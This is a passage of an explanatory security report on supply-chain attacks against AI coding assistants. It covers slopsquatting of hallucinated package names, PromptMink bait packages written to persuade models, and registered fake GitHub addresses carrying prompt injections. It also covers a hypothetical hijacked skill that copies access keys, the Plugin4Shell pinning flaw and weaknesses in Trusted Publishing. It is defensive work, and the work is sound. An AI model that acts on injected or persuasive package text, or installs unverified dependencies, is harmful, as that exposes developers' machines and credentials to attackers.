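Google also disables accounts that it catches misusing Gemini. In one case, a group suspected of spying for China had used Gemini to design an automated system for breaking into networks. The group never got beyond trying to build it, according to Riley, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources involved. It isn't clear whether losing the accounts stopped the project or the group would have failed anyway.

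Banning an account is less effective when the attacker can easily open another. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers were registering accounts automatically, switching between them, and exploiting free trials. They also used intermediary services that hid who was sending the requests. These methods add expense and inconvenience, but a well-organized group can accept both.

Banning accounts would have been the wrong response to the Nx attack, because the malware sent its requests from the victims' accounts. A company could have blocked the requests instead. They were almost identical and came from many unrelated accounts within a few hours, an unusual pattern that is fairly easy to search for once somebody has reported the text.

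Classifiers can also stop an action that the model would otherwise take. Anthropic says the filters in Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the main testing incidents described earlier. This is encouraging, but jailbreakers deliberately disguise their requests from filters, and the models in those incidents were not trying to. The result therefore does not show how well the filters would work against GTG-1002's approach of splitting an attack into routine tasks.

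None of these measures works when an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, so defenders have to look for the attack's effects on their own systems. Kurmi reports that when the security company StepSecurity ran one of the harmful Nx versions, its monitoring tool flagged the package for contacting GitHub during installation, which Nx should never do. That warning did not depend on which assistant the malware used or whether the assistant complied. AI-run attacks may be easier to notice in some respects. In its report on the Russian-speaking hackers, Google found that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces, according to Otto.

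## Assistants that choose malicious packages

A coding assistant can bring malware into a project even if nobody has tampered with the assistant, poisoned its model or given it hidden instructions. For example, the invoicing company's assistant might choose a PDF library that a criminal had published. By contrast, the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder told the agent what to install.

Attackers can make an assistant more likely to choose a malicious package by predicting which nonexistent package names it will generate and publishing malware under those names. They can also publish a malicious package that seems useful and write its description so that assistants are more likely to select it.

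### Why models invent package names

A language model generates package names the way it generates any other text, by predicting likely tokens. For a popular package, the most likely name is nearly always right because it appears often in the training data. For a less common task, the model may generate a name that follows the usual conventions but doesn't belong to any package, an error researchers call package hallucination.

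TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* describes models combining familiar parts, such as "graph" and "orm" (a type of database tool), into plausible new package names. Models also suggest names from one language's registry for projects written in another. Python can cause further confusion because a package's registry name can differ from the name used in code. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) gives the example of opencv-python, which programs import as "cv2".

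Different models often make the same mistake. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) suggests that tutorials and forum posts use informal names for some packages, and that models from different companies learn these names because they train on similar text.

### Slopsquatting and the value of repetition

An invented package name usually does little harm, because the installation fails and the developer or assistant looks for something else. But if someone has published a package under that name, the installation succeeds and no error reveals the mistake. Registering invented names to exploit this is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

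To find suitable names, an attacker can ask a model many ordinary programming questions and check which recommended packages are missing from the registry. The attack depends on the model recommending the same nonexistent packages to other people. If it made up a new name every time, hardly anyone would install the attacker's packages.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how often models name packages that do not exist. Sixteen models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of those did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

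The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% reappeared in all ten runs and 39% never reappeared. An attacker could find the recurring names by repeating the prompts. Restricting the models to more likely tokens did not help, which suggests that many of these names were likely outputs rather than random errors.

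These figures are counts of package names, not installations. Only 7% of the output contained an explicit install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed.

Small tests have shown that people and their tools install packages published under invented names. Spracklen and colleagues cite earlier work by Bar Lanyado, who published one such package and found that people downloaded it and other projects came to depend on it. According to a summary on the programming news site daily.dev, another researcher registered an invented npm name and found downloads from 237 code repositories.

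### Rates for newer models

Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, and checked the answers against the live registries that November. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they named did not exist. The best commercial model in the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the best models seem to have improved little. But the comparison is rough, because Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements. The open-weight model in the group, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.80%, far below the 2024 average for open-source models.

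Smaller models still do much worse. Djire, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested eight models, some small enough to run on a laptop, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages the models named did not exist. Giving the models relevant reference material before they answered reduced this to 11.5%. Raj and Sahu tested models that run on a user's own computer and found hallucination rates of up to 10% on routine tasks but 40% to 73% on prompts designed to elicit invented names.

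All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach customers of several AI companies. An attacker could not register all of these names, because registries reserve some and prohibit others. PyPI's security team said that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names on an earlier version of the list, which had more than 100.

Attackers seem to have made little use of this opportunity. Of the 2,282 names that the models invented in April, 25 (about 1%) had been registered by November. At least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them. Only one of the 104 shared names was registered, although the list had been accidentally public for six months. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries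 had removed.

In August 2026, attackers ran a larger campaign, publishing nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) links the campaign to AI hallucinations. But plausible names fool people too, so the names alone do not show that the attackers got them from a model. The malware ran when a program imported the package and did not need an install script, so npm 12's new default would not have blocked it.

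### From invented names to exposures

In Churilov's tests, between 2.15% and 3.39% of responses contained an invented package name. At a rate of 3%, an attacker who put 1,000 common programming questions to a model would find 30 invented names. If 43% of them came back every time, about 13 would be persistent.

The attacker publishes malware under all 30 names. Over the next month, 100 developers ask each of the 1,000 questions, for a total of 100,000 requests. The expected number of responses that name one of the attacker's packages is:

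100,000 × 0.03 × 0.43 = 1,290

This assumes that each affected response contains one invented name, that the developers use the same model and nearly the same wording as the attacker, and that the registry accepts every name. It leaves out names that recur only some of the time, which would add to the total. It also assumes that newer models repeat invented names as often as those from 2024. Churilov's study cannot confirm that, because it ran each prompt only once per model.

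Not every exposure leads to an infection. If the registry blocked half of the names, and one in ten of the remaining exposures led to an installation, the attacker would reach about 65 machines. Both fractions are guesses. The attacker would reach almost nobody if the model never repeated an invented name, even with the same 3% rate.

### Agents that check the registry

An agent can avoid many invented package names by looking them up before recommending them. TrendAI, a security company, tested this, apparently in 2025, on the ten tasks that had produced the most invented names. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex invented about half as many names as models working alone. Cursor did best when connected to MCP servers that checked live registries, but it still invented a few.

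Newer agents often consult a registry without being told to. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 programming tasks. For npm and PyPI packages, the agents mostly used installation commands that fetch the latest version, and none of the versions they chose were out of date. GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for build pipelines, have no such command. Both agents wrote the version numbers for Actions from memory, and every one was out of date.

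Sharma and colleagues measured outdated versions rather than invented package names, and they built their tasks around very popular packages, whose names a model is unlikely to get wrong. Their results still suggest that an agent's reliability depends partly on whether its usual tools make it consult the registry.

The researchers built YUL, a tool that checks each dependency before the agent can add it to a project and blocks any that do not exist. In one test, they told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. Claude Code complied, and YUL blocked the change.

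That check would not stop slopsquatting, because the attacker's package does exist. It also doesn't show whether a package is the one the developer needs. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a research paper had given as examples of hallucinations and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDFs. The developer needs tabula-py for that, while tabula is an unrelated table formatter last updated in 2012.

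YUL also requires the latest release of every package. This avoids known flaws, but it could lead an agent to choose a harmful update that someone published an hour earlier with a stolen token. A waiting period before adopting new releases might prevent this.

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) used training to cut the rate of invented package names by 88% without making the model worse at coding. However, the method uses the registry to decide which names are real, so an attacker who registers an invented name before training could cause it to be treated as valid.

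#### Whether agents notice a suspicious name

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) put wrong package names in projects' own documents and asked nine combinations of agent and model to set up the projects. None of the products automatically checked packages before installing them, and whether an agent noticed a problem depended on both the model and the product it ran in. In a project whose documents pointed to an untrusted package source rather than a wrong name, Claude Opus 4.8 caught the problem in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 runs in GitHub Copilot's command-line program.

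The agents caught obvious misspellings almost every time but were less reliable with plausible variants, such as azurecore for azure-core. Claude Opus 4.8 caught these variants in all 30 runs, while Cursor's automatic mode caught them in two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught them in 19 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 25 of 30 in GitHub Copilot's command-line program, although this difference could be due to chance.

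Across the tests that used a single wrong name, the agents installed the wrong package 91 times. In 68 of those cases the agent pointed out the problem afterward, when a malicious package could already have run its code. The wrong names came from documents, so these tests do not measure hallucination.

### Invented addresses and unclaimed names

Assistants can also get the addresses of whole projects wrong. A GitHub address includes the name of the project's owner, but a developer may give only the project's name and leave the assistant to fill in the owner. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave a wrong owner for 92% of recently popular projects.

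The researchers registered some of the wrong addresses and asked coding assistants to download the projects. The assistants fetched the researchers' version in 7 to 20 out of 20 runs, depending on the product. The fake projects contained prompt injections, so downloading one could lead to the hijacking of an assistant that was not already compromised. The full attack worked in 20% to 65% of runs.

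Errors in legitimate documentation can lead a coding assistant to a malicious package. Many websites now publish files called llms.txt to help AI agents navigate them. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found references to unclaimed names in such files on 120 domains. After the researchers registered a package under one of these names, a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted their server in less than an hour, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). The agent had followed a company's documentation as intended, and that documentation was not written to deceive it.

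### PromptMink

Attackers can also publish packages that assistants might choose on their merits. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes one such campaign, which the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink. It began in September 2025 and targeted developers of cryptocurrency software. By late April 2026, ReversingLabs had counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages.

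The campaign used two layers of packages. The first-layer packages served as bait. They offered real cryptocurrency functions and detailed documentation, and contained no malicious code themselves. Each had many dependencies, most of them popular and legitimate, but a few came from the second layer and contained malware.

This arrangement let the attackers replace the malware without losing the bait's reputation. When npm removed one of the malicious packages on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and updated the bait to use it. A reviewer who checked only the package an assistant picked would have found nothing harmful.

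At first, the malware collected files likely to contain passwords or wallet keys. Later versions added the attackers' SSH key to victims' machines, and some copied the source code of entire projects.

Pezo attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a hacking group linked to North Korea, based on the campaign's targets, servers and similarity to earlier operations. The security company Panther also found overlap with another campaign linked to North Korea. The attackers continued despite the publicity, and Panther counted nine new packages in the first eight days of May.

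#### How the bait was meant to work

Pezo argues that the attackers wrote the documentation to persuade language models. An assistant looking for a library may choose the one whose description best matches its task. An attacker can write a description that matches a common request, test it on the same models that developers use, and revise it until those models recommend the package. Testing it on human developers would be slower and might expose the attacker.

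An attacker can write a malicious package's documentation to make coding assistants more likely to choose it, much as someone designs a web page to rank highly in a search engine for a particular query. If the documentation merely advertises the package, this is not prompt injection. The assistant is supposed to read descriptions and choose between them, so a filter that looks for hidden commands would find nothing to block.

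#### Whether an assistant made the choice

Pezo gives two examples of AI agents using the bait. In January 2026, a bot called Zora posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that it had created a cryptocurrency token. It said one of the bait packages had a function it needed. This suggests the bot chose the package for its features, but a language model's account of its own decisions is not always accurate.

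The second example is a cryptocurrency trading agent called openpaw-graveyard. On 28 February 2026, someone added the same bait package to the project in a change that listed Claude Opus as a co-author. The bait then brought in the malware. The credit is good evidence that Claude helped make the change, but it does not show whether Claude picked the package or the developer found it and asked Claude to add it. A record of the conversation would show who picked it.

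The documentation is weaker evidence, because a thorough and enthusiastic description also appeals to people. Pezo also writes that the packages were better at deceiving coding agents than at deceiving humans, but gives no figures for either group. *Google warns of rise in open source supply chain attacks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google warned in July 2026 of coding agents adding malicious packages to legitimate projects. The article names no cases, so Google may have been referring to PromptMink.

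Assistants therefore probably helped install PromptMink's packages, and it is plausible that they also chose them. Two examples cannot show how often this happened, or whether the attackers did better with assistants than they would have with people alone.

### Vulnerable code without an attacker

Assistants can also make software less secure when nobody is trying to deceive them, by writing flawed code or choosing packages with known flaws. Spracklen and colleagues cite research in which early code models produced vulnerable code 40% of the time. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 found severe flaws less often, but the two sets of tests are too different to show a trend. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes and found that agents selected versions with known vulnerabilities 2.46% of the time. Bagmar and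 Saraf put the rate for people at 1.64%. An attacker still has to find and exploit a vulnerability, and in many cases nobody will, whereas a malicious package already contains the attacker's code and can do harm as soon as it runs.

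## Securing assistants like open-source packages

Developers have spent years building defenses against malicious packages, and several security writers want to use the same defenses on coding assistants. Gumbley and Ryan advise teams to vet MCP servers and instruction files as carefully as they vet libraries. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, makes a similar case for skills and plugins. The argument runs as follows:

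1. An assistant and its add-ons are third-party code with high privileges.
2. Harm reaches them through the same channels as packages, such as registries, publishing accounts and build pipelines.
3. Package controls work on those channels.
4. Developers should therefore apply package controls to assistants and add-ons.

### How far the comparison holds

The parts of an assistant that a developer installs, including the local program, editor extensions and the scripts in skills, fit the description of privileged third-party code. *Plugin4Shell*, by AIR, which sells security for agent add-ons, points out that plugins inherit the agent's permissions by default, so a malicious plugin does not need to gain more. The language model fits the description less well because the customer usually does not receive a copy to inspect.

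Tampered assistants reach users through the same channels as malicious packages. The rogue Cline release was published with a stolen token, and Amazon Q's harmful code came through its build configuration. Package controls apply directly when an untampered assistant picks a malicious package. They apply less directly to hijacking, where the hostile text may come from a bug report or web page that nobody installs, and to jailbreaking, where a person types the instructions.

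The program that runs an MCP server may be an ordinary package, but the answers the server returns are not. The software company Red Hat (2026) notes that those answers can change without a commit, a review or automated tests.

Two developers can run the same release of an assistant, and only the one who opens a hostile project will be in danger. Packages have a milder version of this problem. An image library can work safely for years and then let an attacker take over when it opens a malformed file. But its maker can patch that flaw, whereas nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection.

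Pinning the version of an assistant's local program fixes only part of what determines the assistant's behavior, because the maker of a hosted model can change the model while the local version number stays the same. In Cursor's automatic mode, the product also chooses which model to use. Rerunning a set of test tasks every week would reveal some changes, though probably not a hidden trigger.

A signature on a skill can show who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not how a model will interpret the instructions. "Run the project's setup script" is harmless in one folder and dangerous in another. Signed code can also be unsafe, but an expert can usually work out what a short script will do by reading it. The effect of a paragraph of English is harder to predict, since two models may respond to it differently.

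These objections limit what package controls can achieve for an assistant. Its files are still worth protecting, because a company benefits from knowing which files it has, who made them and whether they have changed. It is harder to say whether the controls work, since attackers and researchers have recently got past several of them.

### Inventory

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, usually with their versions and sometimes with their hashes. AI versions also list models and the datasets behind them. These lists are mainly useful in an emergency. When Cursor announced that version 2.1.313 of the Claude Code extension was harmful, a company with a complete list of its developers' extensions and their hashes could have found the affected machines in minutes.

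Package managers record what they install, but a developer can add a skill just by copying a folder. Assistants also install packages that their users may never notice. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) mentions that it is difficult to track which library versions a coding agent is using. A list based on a project's source code would also miss software installed later, such as OpenClaw, which was installed by the install script in the rogue Cline release. A company therefore has to inventory its machines as well as its projects.

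An inventory can only partly describe some parts of an assistant. It can list a remote MCP server's address but not what the server will return later, and it can identify a hosted model only by its supplier's name for it.

### Approved sources

A company can restrict its developers to an internal registry or a list of approved packages. Trent recommends this for packages that agents choose. The restriction would stop most slopsquatting because a newly registered name would not be on the list.

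Agents install so many packages that manual approval is difficult. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports an estimate by Bloom Security, which studied dozens of organizations, that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's. The higher figure would be about 16 per working day, not counting dependencies. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) cites the same research but gives two to three direct installations a day on developer machines. The two figures agree only if the lower one is per agent and each machine runs several agents. Even at the lower rate, a person who had to approve each new package would soon be tempted to stop looking closely.

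Anthropic runs a directory of plugins for Claude Code. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic launches official Claude Code plugin directory on GitHub* (2026) reports that every submission is screened automatically, and that those passing a stricter human review earn a badge. Anthropic also cautions that listed plugins may load unverified third-party software. One review can affect many people, since Anthropic shows more than a million installs for each of the two most popular plugins.

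Anthropic's tools for plugin authors reject names that could be mistaken for those of Anthropic's own plugins. But according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code will still install and load a plugin with a rejected name. An imitator who skips those tools and publishes elsewhere can therefore still reach users, unless the users' employer limits them to approved marketplaces.

An approved source can also distribute tampered software. Cursor's own marketplace delivered the tampered Claude Code extension, so a rule allowing only that marketplace would not have blocked it.

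### Pinning and Plugin4Shell

Pinning protects developers from updates they have not chosen. If they pin a version number, they rely on the registry to keep supplying the same file under that number, whereas pinning a hash lets the installer check that the file has not changed.

Claude Code's plugin format has a version field, which Anthropic says pins the plugin to that version until the author changes the field. The version is a label that does not identify the plugin's contents. Marketplaces can offer a stronger guarantee by pinning a plugin to a commit, an exact state of its source code that Git identifies by a hash. Every user should then receive the same code that a reviewer checked at that commit.

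In September 2026, AIR disclosed that four leading agents did not enforce this guarantee: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked that it had received that commit. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make Git supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

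Even careful developers were exposed because Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically by default. An attacker could replace a harmless plugin that a developer already had with a malicious one, and the developer wouldn't have to click anything. AIR notes that marketplaces could not fully close the gap because the missing check belonged in the agent.

AIR reported the flaw to the companies in June. According to Trent, Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents, but Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings. Instead of repairing Gemini CLI, Google retired it and pointed users to Antigravity.

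Supply-chain vulnerabilities in the AI agent ecosystem predate Plugin4Shell, which AIR calls the first. Earlier cases include the flaws that exposed Cline's publishing tokens. Plugin4Shell still matters because four companies made the same mistake with a well-understood control. Any buyer who relies on pinning should test it by changing a pinned plugin and checking whether the agent rejects the result. If the agent compares the hashes, a repository's owner cannot swap the code unnoticed.

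Even when pinning works, it covers only the plugin's files. Red Hat warns that a plugin with a pinned MCP server address still depends on whatever the server's operator chooses to return.

Pins also need frequent updates. Anthropic fixed Plugin4Shell in version 2.1.179 of Claude Code, after AIR's report in June, and had reached 2.1.313 by 29 October. If it skipped no numbers, it published 134 versions in at most five months. A company that reviewed every version before moving its pin would have to complete nearly one review a day, and one that moved its pin once a quarter could wait up to three months for a security fix. Vishal Agarwal, chief technology officer of Averlo, told ReversingLabs that patching fast and pinning tightly "are in structural conflict".

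### Waiting periods

A waiting period, or cooldown, is a compromise between updating immediately and staying on an old version. The package manager ignores each new release until it has been public for a set time, which gives researchers and scanners a chance to find malware in it. But Datadog found that half of the organizations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release.

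The tools are now widely available. *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Willison, 2026) reports that pnpm and Yarn, two alternatives to npm's own program, added waiting periods in September 2025 and that npm followed in February 2026. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes dependency updates automatically, has had the feature since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot and found that 135, about 9%, had adopted the feature by the end of April 2026. Most chose a delay of seven days. The study excluded one further project that had mistyped the setting's name and so had no delay.

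#### Three releases and a 48-hour wait

Suppose every user of Nx, Cline and the Claude Code extension had waited 48 hours before accepting a new release. The table compares that delay with the time each harmful release was available.

| Release | Time available | Time left in the 48-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nx, main package | about 4 hours 12 minutes | about 43 hours 48 minutes |
| Nx, last of the related packages | almost 12 hours | just over 36 hours |
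| Cline 2.3.0 | about 8 hours | about 40 hours |
| Claude Code extension | about 11 hours 8 minutes | about 36 hours 52 minutes |

All of the harmful releases would have been removed before anyone's installer accepted them. Datadog calculates that even a 12-hour wait would have stopped the Nx attack from spreading, though with almost no margin for the last of the related packages. Based on Cursor's times, the same wait would have left a margin of less than an hour for the Claude Code extension.

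The 48-hour wait might not have blocked the extension, because the attacker replaced the file behind an existing version number. An editor that counted from Anthropic's original release date might have treated the altered file as old enough to install. The wait is certain to work only if any change to the file restarts it, so the editor must track file hashes. A waiting period in npm's settings would have made no difference, because the editor downloads its extensions separately.

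The comparison also assumes that somebody would have found the malware while everyone else waited. If only victims notice an attack, a universal delay postpones it. Researchers often look at new releases before most users do, however. When attackers published malicious versions of the TanStack web-development packages in May 2026, researchers and outside contributors found them within roughly 20 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). Malware that does nothing on installation tends to take longer to find, and Datadog expects some attackers to delay their code until the usual waiting period has passed.

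*Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites a review by William Woodruff in which eight of ten supply-chain attacks had a window of less than a week. Such reviews can include only discovered attacks, so they may make detection look faster than it is. A slower example is MALFEX, an npm campaign that began in August 2023. Arghire (2026) reports in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* that its eight malicious packages had collected 40,000 downloads by October 2026. A 48-hour wait does not protect someone who installs a malicious package months after its release.

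#### A skill that turns harmful later

Suppose a harmless skill for writing release notes has been public for a month when the invoicing company installs it on 1 March. On 1 June the skill's author gives up the repository, and a criminal takes it over and adds an instruction to copy the project's access keys into each set of notes.

If the installer checks only the skill's age, it will accept the change because the skill is four months old. If it treats each edit as a new release, the company will get the harmful version on 3 June instead, unless someone notices the new sentence first. AIR describes the takeover of 925 skills already in use through their repositories, which affected 134,000 agents. Pinning the skill to a commit would stop this attack, provided the agent checks the pin. A company has no comparable protection against an MCP server that changes its answers, because the new answer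 takes effect as soon as the assistant requests it.

#### The cost of delayed fixes

*Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) recommends a seven-day delay and describes it as free. The delay costs nothing to set up, but it also holds back security fixes. If a company receives five fixes a year for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, a 48-hour delay adds ten days of exposure over the year, counting each flaw separately, and a seven-day delay adds 35. A developer who applied the seven-day delay to Claude Code itself would have kept the Plugin4Shell flaw for an extra week.

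Exceptions to the waiting period can reduce this problem. For example, pnpm lets a project exempt packages that it trusts. But an attacker with a stolen token can control a trusted package and describe a harmful release as an urgent fix. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that waiting periods should be only a fallback because they cannot distinguish a maintainer's real fix from an attacker's release. Sonatype sells tools for assessing packages, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the point is sound. A safer exception would require a security advisory from someone other than the publisher.

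Waiting a few days before installing most routine updates seems worthwhile. Few of them fix anything urgent, and the harmful releases that did the most damage quickly were often removed by the next day.

### Signing and provenance

A signature ties a file to whoever holds a particular key. A provenance attestation adds a signed record of where and how the file was built. npm creates one automatically for packages that use Trusted Publishing, a feature generally available since July 2025.

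Trusted Publishing removes the long-lived token that attackers stole and used against Nx and Cline. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow may publish a package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, and npm exchanges this for a credential that expires within minutes. Attackers have since published harmful packages with valid attestations through this system.

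#### Malware with valid provenance

The TanStack release in May 2026 was part of an attack by a self-spreading program called Mini Shai-Hulud. All 84 malicious releases, across 42 packages, came through TanStack's real build pipeline. According to SLSA (2026), from the project behind a widely used standard for build provenance, an outsider's proposed change ran in a trusted part of the pipeline and left altered files in a shared cache, much like the route into Cline that Khan described. When the release workflow loaded those files, the attacker's code took the workflow's identity token and published the packages.

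The attestations correctly listed TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, but an attacker had taken over the build they described.

SLSA grades build systems by level. At Level 2, which npm's provenance meets, a hosted service runs the build and signs a record of it. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from altering each other's caches or accessing its signing keys. Some reports said the TanStack packages had Level 3 attestations, but the project explains that the build service did not meet that standard. A service that met it would have blocked this attack, but would not have corrected the unsafe workflow setting that first let the outsider's code run.

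Three weeks later, an attacker used a Red Hat maintainer's account to publish more than 30 malicious packages. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that Red Hat had protected its main branch, so the attacker created temporary branches and published from those. npm checked the repository and the workflow's file name but not the branch. The attestations recorded the temporary branches in a permanent public log, but nobody checked them. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers published another compromised npm package with valid provenance in September.

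#### The flaw in Trusted Publishing

The attackers in the TanStack and Red Hat cases needed access to the victim's pipeline or account. Bloom Security found an attack that needed neither. npm identified each trusted repository by its name, although GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, its old name could become free. A stranger could then create a new repository under that name and publish the package.

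Bloom found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. It tested the attack only on packages and repositories it controlled. Zorz reports that nobody knows whether criminals had used the attack.

Bloom reported the problem on 6 June 2026, and GitHub announced a change on 2 October. The first successful release now ties a package's settings to the repository's permanent identity, and settings expire after 48 hours if they have not led to a release. In its statement, GitHub did not say whether it also tied older settings to a permanent identity. If it did not, some packages could still be exposed.

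A stranger's release would also have carried a valid attestation. In each of these cases, however, there was something that a more thorough check could have caught:

| Case | What looked right | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | Repository, workflow and branch | The workflow runs that published the packages had ended in failure |
| Red Hat | Repository and workflow file name | The branch was a temporary one |
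| Trusted Publishing flaw | Repository name and workflow file name | The repository's permanent number had changed |

A user who checked only that a package had valid provenance would have accepted all three. Checking the branch would have exposed the Red Hat packages, but most users have no tool that does this. The TanStack attack was even harder to spot from outside, because ordinary provenance verification tools don't check whether a workflow run succeeded.

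npm's newest control puts a person back in the process. With staged publishing, a release waits until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. BoostSecurity says this would have stopped the Red Hat attack, but complained in June that few maintainers would turn it on. Since 3 September, new Trusted Publishing settings have allowed staged releases by default, according to npm's documentation, and the maintainer decides whether to permit direct ones too. Older settings still work as before.

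#### What this means for assistants

An assistant's maker can use all of these measures for the program it ships. If Cline had used Trusted Publishing, it would have had no long-lived npm token to steal, and an intruder would have had to publish while the workflow was running. The TanStack attackers did that, so Trusted Publishing would have reduced Cline's risk without eliminating it.

Signatures would have helped most with the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. The attacker had no access to Anthropic's keys, so an editor that required Anthropic's signature would have rejected the altered file. Signatures would not have helped with the harmful version of Amazon Q, because Amazon released it itself.

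Signatures on skills and instruction files could at least distinguish a team's own files from a stranger's. An assistant that loaded only instruction files signed by the project's owners would have ignored the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. But it would still have to read unsigned bug reports and web pages to do its job.

### Scanning

Scanners can check a package or add-on for signs of malware before anyone installs it. Since September 2026, maintainers have been able to approve a staged npm release only after a malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

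Scanning also works well on the code in add-ons, but it has its usual weaknesses. Datadog says its scanner, GuardDog, finds malicious packages only when it has rules for the signs a particular attacker leaves. Human reviewers also have trouble spotting malicious code. In Red Hat's example, a few added lines that read a credentials file and attach its contents to a routine usage report can look like an ordinary change to a program's logging.

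Trent notes that conventional scanners often miss harmful instructions in prose. A scanner that uses a language model can read them, but the attacker's text could manipulate it, just as it could a coding assistant. The attackers who put requests about weapons into their malware probably wanted such a scanner to refuse to analyze the file, and a more careful attacker might try to make it classify the file as safe. It is therefore best to give such a scanner no tools or credentials.

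A pass can also mean less than users expect. ClawHub's *CC Plugin* (2026) reports that a skill for managing Claude Code plugins passed the scan, but it also tells users to review the skill's commands before approving them and notes that the scanner does not run the skills it checks. The scan report in skills.sh's *claude-plugins-reference-2026* (2026) warns that a similar skill may bring in outside instructions while the agent is working, and a scanner can't check those in advance.

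Scanners for skills will also produce many false alarms if malicious skills are rare. Trent cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious. Imagine a scanner that catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 skills with 157 malicious ones, it would catch about 149 and flag about 998 harmless ones. Only 13% of its warnings would be correct:

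149 ÷ (149 + 998) ≈ 0.13

The scanner's error rates are invented, and the true number of malicious skills may be well above 157. Snyk confirmed a higher share, about 2%, in its smaller collection. The share also varies between registries, as Koi's 12% on ClawHub shows. But if most warnings are false, users will learn to ignore them, so a registry needs people to check what the scanner flags.

### Official guidance

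Official bodies have mostly adapted their existing advice on software supply chains. SLSA, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), tells users to check that a package came from the expected builder and source, not just that it has a valid signature. After the TanStack attack, it also advised projects to use build services that keep their signing keys inaccessible to builds, and to watch for releases from failed workflow runs.

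The Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, also relies on provenance and on checking that releases are intact, according to Heffner. The US government meanwhile wants organizations to fix exploited flaws faster than before, because attackers are using automation to exploit them sooner. Heffner reconciles these checks with faster repairs by having companies install fixes for exploited flaws quickly, and apply a waiting period and provenance checks to all other updates. This rule is sensible for assistants too, though someone has to decide whether each release fixes an exploited flaw.

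*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) recommends digital signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of an AI system's components. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it with partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK before coding agents were common. The guidance is more useful for a company that runs its own models than for one whose developers add skills to a hosted assistant.

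OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, deals with add-ons more directly. Its Agentic Skills Top 10 rates malicious skills and supply-chain compromise as critical, Trent reports. It also lists excessive privileges, weak isolation and untrusted outside instructions. An add-on can have any of these problems even if its publisher is honest, its signature is valid and its pin works.

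## Confining assistants like containers

The advice to treat coding assistants like containers can refer to two practices. One is checking a container image before running it, by scanning it, verifying its signature and pinning its hash, much as one would for a package. The other is isolating the program while it runs, so that it can reach only the files and network connections it needs.

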